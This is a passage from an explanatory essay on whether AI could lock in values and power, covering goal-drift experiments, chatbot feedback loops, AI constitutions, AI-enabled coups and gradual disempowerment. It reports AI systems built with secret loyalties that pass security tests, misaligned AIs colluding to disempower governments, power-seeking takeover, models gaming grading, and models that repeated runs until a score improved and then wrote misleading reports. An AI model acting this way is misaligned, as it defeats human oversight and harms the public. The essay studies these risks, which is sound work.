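Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it started with. An agent here is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift by having models manage money for a fictional firm. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. An agent that normally put 80% of its budget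 into stocks that suited its original goal, but only 60% under this pressure, would have a drift score of 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Every model drifted less when told that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal". With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift comes partly from pattern-matching, because agents tend to continue patterns in their past actions more as the record of those actions gets longer.

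Newer models drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation with models released up to late 2025. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year.

The researchers then gave the newer models a record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. In a harder variant, where the earlier agent had been following a temporary goal, many models spent new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across these tests. The effect depends a good deal on the task, however. Most of the models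 recovered well in a simulated emergency room, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than trading.

Inherited drift is a problem for the proposal to keep an institution loyal to its founders' goal by resetting its AI. The fresh copy still has to read the files its predecessors left, and those may reflect years of gradual drift from that goal. Withholding some of the files would help only if someone could tell which ones were safe to share.

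The emergency-room test also shows why low drift is not always good. The agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure to drift came from patients dying and administrators asking for the sickest to go first. An agent with a perfect score ignored both the deaths and the requests. Menon and colleagues point out that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct.

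Such tests are weak evidence about how a model would behave over a century. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times, for a total of 300 simulated quarters per model. A model with an independent 0.5% chance of drifting in any given quarter would have about a 22% chance of completing all ten runs without drifting, but only about a 13% chance of lasting a single simulated century. A model could therefore pass this experiment and still be almost certain to fail over the periods that matter for lock-in. Longer tests could rule out lower rates of drift, but no test of a present model can cover the new technologies and social changes that the institution would face.

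There is some evidence that trained values last better than instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents wrote software under a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. They were much more likely to break rules that went against security or privacy than rules that protected either one. Anyone who wanted an AI to keep an unusual goal would probably have to train it to hold that goal, because a model given only a written instruction might gradually drift back to the values it already had.

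But finding out what a model values is difficult too. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four widely used models the same dilemmas, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks to carry out. The values a model showed in its answers often differed strikingly from those it showed in its actions. An institution that checked its AI only by questioning it could be preserving values its founders didn't intend.

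### Do chatbots narrow what people think?

Values might also become entrenched in people. Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows mathematically why this can go wrong. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy theory but gains 100 for each one after that, so over a long enough period it does best by converting him.

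An AI that always went by Bob's original preferences would not try to change them. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be very useful. The result concerns incentives and doesn't show how strongly real chatbots influence people.

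Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, look at what could happen to a whole population. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people in turn. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight λ₂. The group is certain never to settle on the truth if

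$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people and weights of 0.1 in both directions, the left side is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would cross the threshold. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though part of it is their own opinion repeated back to them. Above the threshold, this repeated evidence accumulates faster than new observations, so early mistakes are never corrected.

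Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to pass than a chatbot's millions of users suggest. Fact-checking also works against lock-in, as does anything an AI learns from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, which is a weaker condition than value lock-in and could happen without anybody steering.

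They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, whose starting opinions came from an internet debating forum. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the agents' views and broadcast a summary. The agents then revised their views based on how much they had been instructed to trust the authority. On all four topics, including whether population decline would be good for the young, the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, a population that began in two opposed camps was almost unanimous after 200 rounds.

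The agents never received new evidence about the topics, which makes agreement much easier. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) adds another reason for caution. It assigned simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and had them talk to each other. Very few changed their values after the first two conversations (1.9% with GPT-4o and 6.4% with the less stable Gemma-4-E4B, on a strict measure). Yet many with moderate profiles ended up closer to the traditional, security-minded end of the survey's scale, and the population no longer matched the one the researchers had specified. So when simulated people converge, the cause may be the model used to simulate them rather than anything that would happen among real people.

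To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts people wrote about, concentrating on morality, politics and religion, and measured how closely related these were. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The clearer finding was that, in all three cases they had data for, the trend turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though one of these results depended on how they measured diversity. When they analysed the most active 1% of users separately, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

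This is the best evidence so far of such a loop outside the laboratory, but it is weak. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may type a narrower range of things into a chatbot because they have learned what it is good for, while still disagreeing with each other as much as before. A year of data is also too little to show whether the drops are temporary or permanent.

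Earlier laboratory experiments, which Qiu and colleagues review, found that AI systems could reduce the diversity of people's opinions and amplify their biases, but mostly in artificial settings where people did not influence the AI in turn. Research on recommendation algorithms suggests that more data may not settle the question quickly. Researchers have studied for years, sometimes with randomised trials, whether those algorithms trap people in echo chambers, and the findings still conflict.

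Replacing models rapidly gives less protection against entrenching values than one might expect. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that each new model learns from people whom the previous one has influenced, so each new release would continue the feedback loop.

### Who writes the values?

A few companies write down the values they want the most widely used AI systems to have. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* announced a text that explains what sort of entity the company wants Claude to be and why. The text is 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, *Scaling Laws* podcast), and Anthropic uses it both when training Claude on examples and during reinforcement learning. *Claude's Constitution* says it is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, but also says that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision.

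OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. At the same time, it dropped much of the older, detailed guidance on style.

These documents shape systems that very many people consult, so a small change in wording could have wide effects. The experiment by Li and colleagues makes it plausible that the wording matters. But the documents change often. Anthropic's constitution, for example, is more than twice as long as the "soul document" that preceded it.

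On the other hand, it kept nearly all of the earlier text. A company can retire a model after a few months and train its successor on much the same document, so values could far outlast any particular model. Whether they did would depend on the company, its owners, its competitors and the governments that regulate it, all of which have changed a great deal over any past century.

Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, because a current model may have flawed values without knowing it. Safety here includes not undermining human oversight. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also means that a model that followed the constitution would not try to stop the company's future owners from writing a very different constitution.

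## What else could make this century's choices last, and how soon?

New rulers have usually rewritten the laws of old ones, and an AI-run institution is one proposed way to stop this. MacAskill describes several others in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, each of which would remove an ordinary reason societies change. All of them concern persistence, the first of the four conditions, though some would also give people more control.

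He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end. Whether the current one will end depends on what has been causing the change and whether anything will remove those causes.

### Rulers who don't die and subjects made to order

One cause of political change is that rulers die. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely. He could then have ruled indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A cure for ageing would give rulers a new motive to shape the distant future, because someone who expects to be alive in the year 3000 has a reason to care who is in power then, even without an ideology.

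However, Sandberg's estimate of only four extra years in power suggests that most dictators fall for reasons other than old age. A ruler who lived for a thousand years might also change his goals.

Values change between generations too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. After AGI, most new beings would probably be AI systems, and somebody would choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely supported him, and wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents and companies could lock in the conventional morality of the day by giving it to every new mind, without intending to steer the future.

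The designers would have to get the preferences right, but alignment training for today's models often fails to carry over to new situations. Society could also keep changing if different groups designed different kinds of beings and some groups grew faster than others.

The third mechanism would stop people from changing their own minds. Digital people, and perhaps eventually biological ones, might be able to edit their beliefs and preferences directly. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some of these changes would be self-protecting. For example, someone might choose to want to obey a certain religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. Communities might pressure ordinary members to make similar changes.

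MacAskill points out that this matters in the long run only if the people who modify themselves hold power for a very long time. That may be difficult, because a ruler who can't discover that he is wrong is at a disadvantage against rivals who can, unless his fixed beliefs have little to do with staying in power.

### No new inventions, no more conquests

New technology has often brought down an existing order. This would stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. Invention would probably slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remained. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid blunders, and they could protect themselves from droughts and epidemics.

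Nobody knows how far away technological maturity is, or whether such a point exists. Inventions would arrive faster than ever on the way there, so a regime would have to survive the most disruptive period in history before it could benefit from the slowdown in invention that followed.

Conquest might end as well, if defending territory became permanently easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. But if defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, nobody could invent a weapon to take it away. Several powers could then keep their borders indefinitely, even if none of them dominated the world. This would not protect them from revolts, or from rulers who changed their minds.

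The first division of territory in space could be unusually important. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them. Governments might instead auction them or divide them by a formal rule, and the owners might later trade them, but the first allocation would still strongly affect the final one.

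This mechanism fails if somebody finds a way to attack a star system using few resources, or if the settlers stop being loyal. A message from Earth would take tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy, so the people who sent the settlers could do very little to correct them.

Each of these developments removes only some causes of change, and the remaining ones can still end a regime. Suppose a regime faces four independent dangers, each with a 0.25% chance per year of ending it, or about 1% in total. Removing three raises its chance of lasting 1,000 years from 0.004% to about 8%, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years is still practically zero.

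### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill argues that rulers could lock in their power without removing every danger at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in.

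It matters a great deal whether the risk falls over time. A regime with a constant 1% risk of ending each year has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of lasting 1,000 years, or about 0.004%. Now take a regime that faces a 10% risk in each successive period, where the first period is ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. After 17 periods it will have lasted

$$10\times(2^{17}-1)=1{,}310{,}710\ \text{years}$$

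and its chance of getting that far is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%.

The two regimes start out almost equally fragile, because a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. But the second regime's yearly risk halves with each new period, and by the seventeenth it is about one in six million.

The result is sensitive to the 10% figure. With a 5% risk per period, the chance of lasting 1.3 million years is about 42%. With 20% it is about 2%, and with 50% it is less than one in 100,000. Even with a 10% risk, the regime's chance of lasting 1.3 billion years is only about 6%, and it keeps falling after that. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the regime must also reduce the risk per *period*. If that risk started at 10% and halved each period, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never ending.

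### Has any real regime become safer with age?

Studies of past states give little support to this idea. Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires fitted a constant risk of collapse, with an average life of about 220 years. At that rate, about one empire in a hundred would last a millennium. A 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which Hanson later added to his essay on world government, is less favourable still. It found that among hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off.

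Individual leaders look more promising. The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found in 1991 that leaders become less likely to lose power the longer they have held it. But the average risk can fall without any leader becoming safer. If 50 weak leaders each have a 20% risk of losing power every year, and 50 strong ones each have a 2% risk, the average risk starts at 11%. Ten years later, most of the weak leaders have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 4%.

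MacAskill's example is the United States, whose founders wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions around the same ideas, the founders will have influenced the very distant future in a way they would have liked. This is a possible case of escape velocity, but the 250 years are weak evidence for it, because about a third of states would last that long under the constant risk of collapse that Arbesman found.

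None of these states had AGI, digital minds or permanent borders, so the historical record can't rule out a regime whose risk keeps falling. But it gives no reason to expect one without the new technologies, so the argument depends almost entirely on them.

### Does intelligence create its own dangers?

Those technologies could also raise the risk. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens its own species' survival. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without endangering themselves, while humans have in about 300,000 years, and mostly in the last century, acquired several ways to cause their own extinction, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

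Klotz thinks this happens because the knowledge that helps people cure diseases also helps them make worse ones, and because people's power to change the world exceeds their ability to predict the results. Even a well-aligned AGI would have the same problem, and it might develop dangerous capabilities much faster than humans did. If Klotz is right, a regime that kept getting cleverer would keep creating new threats to itself, and its yearly risk might never fall in the way escape velocity requires.

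The biological evidence for this is weak. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species chosen because they have lasted, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and most species that lacked general intelligence have died out. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, but that is because they breed slowly, which wouldn't apply to machines that can copy themselves. He accepts that 300,000 years is far too short to settle the matter, and that a more advanced intelligence might survive disasters that no species has yet been able to prevent.

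His argument about power and prediction doesn't depend on the crabs, though, and is harder to dismiss. Technological maturity would stop new dangers from appearing, but every weapon already invented would still exist. If intelligence did lead to extinction, this century's choices could still have permanent effects, but nobody would have steered the outcome.

### A century of progress in ten years?

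MacAskill expects many of these mechanisms to arrive within years or decades of each other, because he expects AGI to speed up research enormously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They might therefore have to make permanent choices about AI-run institutions or claims to outer space with very little time to think.

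The paper's main calculation compares the growth of AI and human research effort. Better algorithms and larger training runs together cut the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability by a factor of about 10 each year, while the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase the number of AI workers 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI can do as much research as all human scientists, total research effort would start growing at roughly the AI rate.

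Physical limits would slow this growth within about a decade. It could then continue only through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more chips. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the quality of the software. The first commercial photocopiers helped engineers design the next ones, but so slightly that the loop stopped at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the AI loop would sustain itself.

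All of this assumes that AI can replace human researchers, which in late 2026 it can't quite do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Adjusted for the extra time it took, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups were misleading about having done so.

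The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, probably because it had memorised the human paper, but still didn't match the original result. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast.

### What the companies report

AI could already be making research faster without being able to do the whole job. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also says that overall progress will probably not rise as quickly as the company's measures of code written and experiments run.

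In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

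The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and Google's report also describes such help. That help could be important without speeding up research overall, for instance if each further improvement was harder to find. The report formally assessed whether research had sped up, so it is the better evidence on that question. The head of a laboratory also has a reason to make its progress sound impressive.

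The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on the company's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. When METR included models from all developers, the overall speed-up was only 1.4 times.

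The acceleration is in well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't check much of the case for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Some readers drew dramatic conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Whether the acceleration compounds is the same question as whether the software feedback loop sustains itself, and we can't settle it from a single doubling of speed.

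One possible bottleneck is judgement. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks with no automatic test of success. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models learn most easily where a computer can check their answers, and nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth choosing.

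Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require a tenfold acceleration across all technology. The strongest measurement so far is of a speedup of about twofold, in AI research at one company. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow. But AI research may well have sped up already, and few people expected even that much so soon.

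If the tenfold acceleration never comes, the mechanisms could still appear one at a time over several centuries. The argument that choices could last would be largely unaffected, but the argument that this century's choices are the ones that matter would be much weaker, because later generations would make many of the choices and would have more time to think about them.

### A third of the uncertainty

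In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years. He also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, using one definition of AGI.

His overall estimate, which rests on judgement rather than measurement, is that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. A one-third fall in variance would mean the odds moving from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other. Somebody in 2100 would have a much better idea of which outcome to expect, but would still have about a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

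MacAskill attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. He also thinks extinction would determine less about the long-run future than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no other species on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%.

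MacAskill's estimate of one third covers everything that might narrow the range of outcomes, including accidents and the results of competition. Even if it is right, the share that anyone could deliberately influence may be much smaller.

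## Who would hold control: a few people, AI systems or nobody?

The second condition for steering is control, and people who expect AI to settle the long-run future disagree about who would have it. Some expect a few people to seize power with the help of obedient AI. Others expect AI systems to seize it. Still others think companies and governments will gradually hand decisions to machines until people have little influence left, without anyone having planned it. Power might also stay about as widely spread as it is today.

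### Why dictators have needed other people

No dictator can run a country alone. Soldiers have to fight for him, officials have to carry out his orders, and workers have to produce something he can tax. Any of these groups can refuse, but the greatest danger often comes from the people closest to him. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026) reports that insiders brought down two-thirds of the dictators in the political scientist Milan Svolik's data. If AI removed that danger and left the others unchanged, a dictator's yearly risk of losing power would drop to about a third of its current level.

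Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could free rulers from depending on other people. A very small group, or one person, could take over even an established democracy by using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

A ruler could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. Davidson and colleagues worry about this most in the military, where a powerful head of state could press for weapons that follow his orders even when they break the law. They expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could easily rush their adoption. AI officials could watch opponents and censor the news, and AI workers would make strikes harmless. Once in power, the ruler could also replace the people who helped him get there.

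The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a new generation of systems that secretly serve him. That generation would design the next one, and no other human would need to know. Military robots running on these systems could pass every security test and carry out a coup later. Each new member of a human conspiracy raises the risk that someone will talk, but an AI conspiracy could grow to millions of copies of a few compromised systems without that problem.

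Senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its plans, weapons and hacking to gain enough power for a coup.

All of this requires AI systems to do what the plotters want very reliably, and today's alignment training often fails to carry over to unusual situations such as a coup. Until machines have replaced most of the soldiers, the plotters also face the risk that soldiers will refuse orders. But they only need enough loyal machines to defeat whoever resists, and a military that had automated for legitimate reasons might already own them.

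Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical jobs from more than one supplier. Each measure adds people who would have to go along with a coup, so together they would partly restore the check that automation removes.

### From one country to the whole world

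Someone who took over a country in a coup could steer humanity's future only if they also dominated the other countries, or at least made sure that none of them could undo the result. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a forum post about the report, suggests that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads on superhuman AI.

Such a country might not need to conquer anyone. Tom Davidson considered this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an August 2025 essay in Forethought's newsletter. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate and one is a year ahead, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. If growth speeds up, as it might for a while after AGI, that ratio increases even if the second country follows the same path a year later.

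A simple formula shows how. Let the leader's output at time t be C/(T − t), which rises faster and faster as t approaches some date T, and let a second country follow the same path L years behind. The leader's output divided by the follower's is then

$$\frac{T-t+L}{T-t}$$

If a follower lags the leader by one year, the leader is 1.1 times as large as the follower ten years before T, twice as large one year before, and 13 times as large one month before.

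Nothing can grow like this for long. When growth slows, the follower reaches the leader's level a year later and the gap closes, unless the leader has meanwhile taken something the follower can't get back, such as territory in space. So the leader would have to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and rivals would have a strong reason to prevent that.

The gap would also have to be very large. No country produces more than a quarter of the world's GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Starting from a quarter, a country's economy would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's to produce half of world output, and grow about 300-fold to produce 99%. If it grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, it would reach half in about five years and 99% in about 24. During those years other countries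 could copy its technology, buy its AI, or threaten it with war.

### Could a company do it?

Cotra (2026) describes a faster route in *Could a company overpower nations?*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will represent much more progress. If research runs twice as fast, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals about six months of ordinary progress. If it runs ten times as fast, the same lead equals about two and a half years.

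Cotra writes that at that point, the leading company's AI might be the only AI good enough to protect anyone from the company's own systems. The police and the army would then depend on that company. If it had trained its systems to follow its chief executive's orders, the chief executive could turn them against the state. The company could also keep its best systems for itself and use them to design advanced weapons.

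Keeping several companies level with each other would help protect people from any one of them, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe, which increases the risk of AI takeover. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules.

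Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also listed AI companies among the possible threats in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he was more worried about the Chinese Communist Party. He called it awkward for the head of an AI company to include them. AI companies have the data centres, models and expertise, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei has an interest in ranking the Party higher because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, but including his own industry goes against his interest.

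### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), also from Forethought's newsletter, is the most detailed recent attempt to put numbers on these routes. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of both would therefore get about 14% for this scenario, plus whatever chance they see of a few people taking over in other ways.

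Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's home government would probably notice the threat and is strong enough to step in.

This is a reasonable objection to Cotra's scenario, but the same strength makes a head of government more dangerous. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would bring its own problems of concentrated power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot".

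The ranges around the estimates are wide. nonplus acknowledges combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence, and small changes in those guesses can alter the result a lot. For example, a route that needs four independent steps has about a 6% chance if each step has a 50% chance, and 24% if each has a 70% chance. The 23% figure is best read as one informed person's opinion that the danger is neither negligible nor the most likely outcome.

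### AI systems that take power for themselves

Davidson and colleagues observe that the argument for AI takeover has almost the same structure as their argument about coups. In the takeover argument, people develop superhuman AI, the AI turns out to be misaligned and power-seeking, and it seizes power for itself. The coup argument changes only the second step, so that a small group controls the AI, which then seizes power for that group.

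An AI might seek power because having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. If its goals differed from its makers', it might therefore try to escape their control. Training could give it the wrong goals. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading.

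Cotra describes one way a takeover might happen. Every military comes to depend on AI because the other militaries have it, and developers all train it in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems are both severely misaligned, they may cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differ. Each might gain more by bargaining with the other than by continuing to serve its own government, in which case a rival's AI would not protect anyone.

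Some of this has begun to appear in current systems, which have tried to cover up forbidden actions and directed cyber exploits at real people. That is good evidence of misalignment but weaker evidence of a lasting pursuit of power, because hiding a forbidden action may just help a model succeed at its current task. Christiano's warning is an expert's judgement about where this leads, and because it covers only three years, we will find out fairly soon whether he was right.

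Rule by AI would count as steering only if a system or coalition of systems foresaw a lasting outcome and acted to bring it about. The systems wouldn't need to have feelings. A single AI that took over to pursue a fixed goal, and then defended that goal for a million years, would be steering as much as any dictator. But many systems that each pursued a high score, and pushed people aside in the process, would have no more of a plan than the prehistoric hunters had. The human developers would not have steered in either case, since they would have changed the trajectory by accident.

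If AI rulers couldn't align their own successors, control might also pass from one misaligned system to another, with each holding it for a while.

Some people doubt that it is useful to separate human takeover from AI takeover. The forum post *New 80k problem profile* lists two of their objections: most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, making it hard to tell at the time which kind was happening, and most of the future's value would be lost whoever ended up in charge. This confusion seems likely, since a general who launched a coup with AI he didn't fully control might later discover that the AI was in charge. But the distinction still matters for prevention, because a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't seize power for itself but would make the general's coup easier.

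### How everyone could lose control

Control could also disappear without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that societies serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that AI will make that participation unnecessary in one area after another.

In the economy, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and later let it make decisions that managers used to make. People lose their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. In culture, AI makes more and more of what people read and watch, and ideas may spread because they suit AI systems or exploit human weaknesses. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, whose work it no longer needs.

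When people lose control in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. Companies that own the AI can use their wealth to influence the law. A government with AI that shapes opinion can make it difficult for citizens to organise, and citizens who can't organise won't get laws that protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of control could become permanent and eventually lead to extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that a machine economy might use for something else.

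Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this. If a manager's competitors replace their staff with AI, she has to do the same or lose the company, even if she dislikes doing it and her AI does exactly what she asks. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this the "Phase 2" problem, because it remains after people have solved alignment and avoided catastrophic misuse. It adds that this "gradual" process may take only a few years.

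People could lose control in this sense and still live comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but no longer influence where civilisation is going. The loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. Dependence alone doesn't make it permanent. A city's inhabitants depend completely on its electricity supply, for example, but can still vote out whoever runs it badly.

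### What chatbot users already hand over

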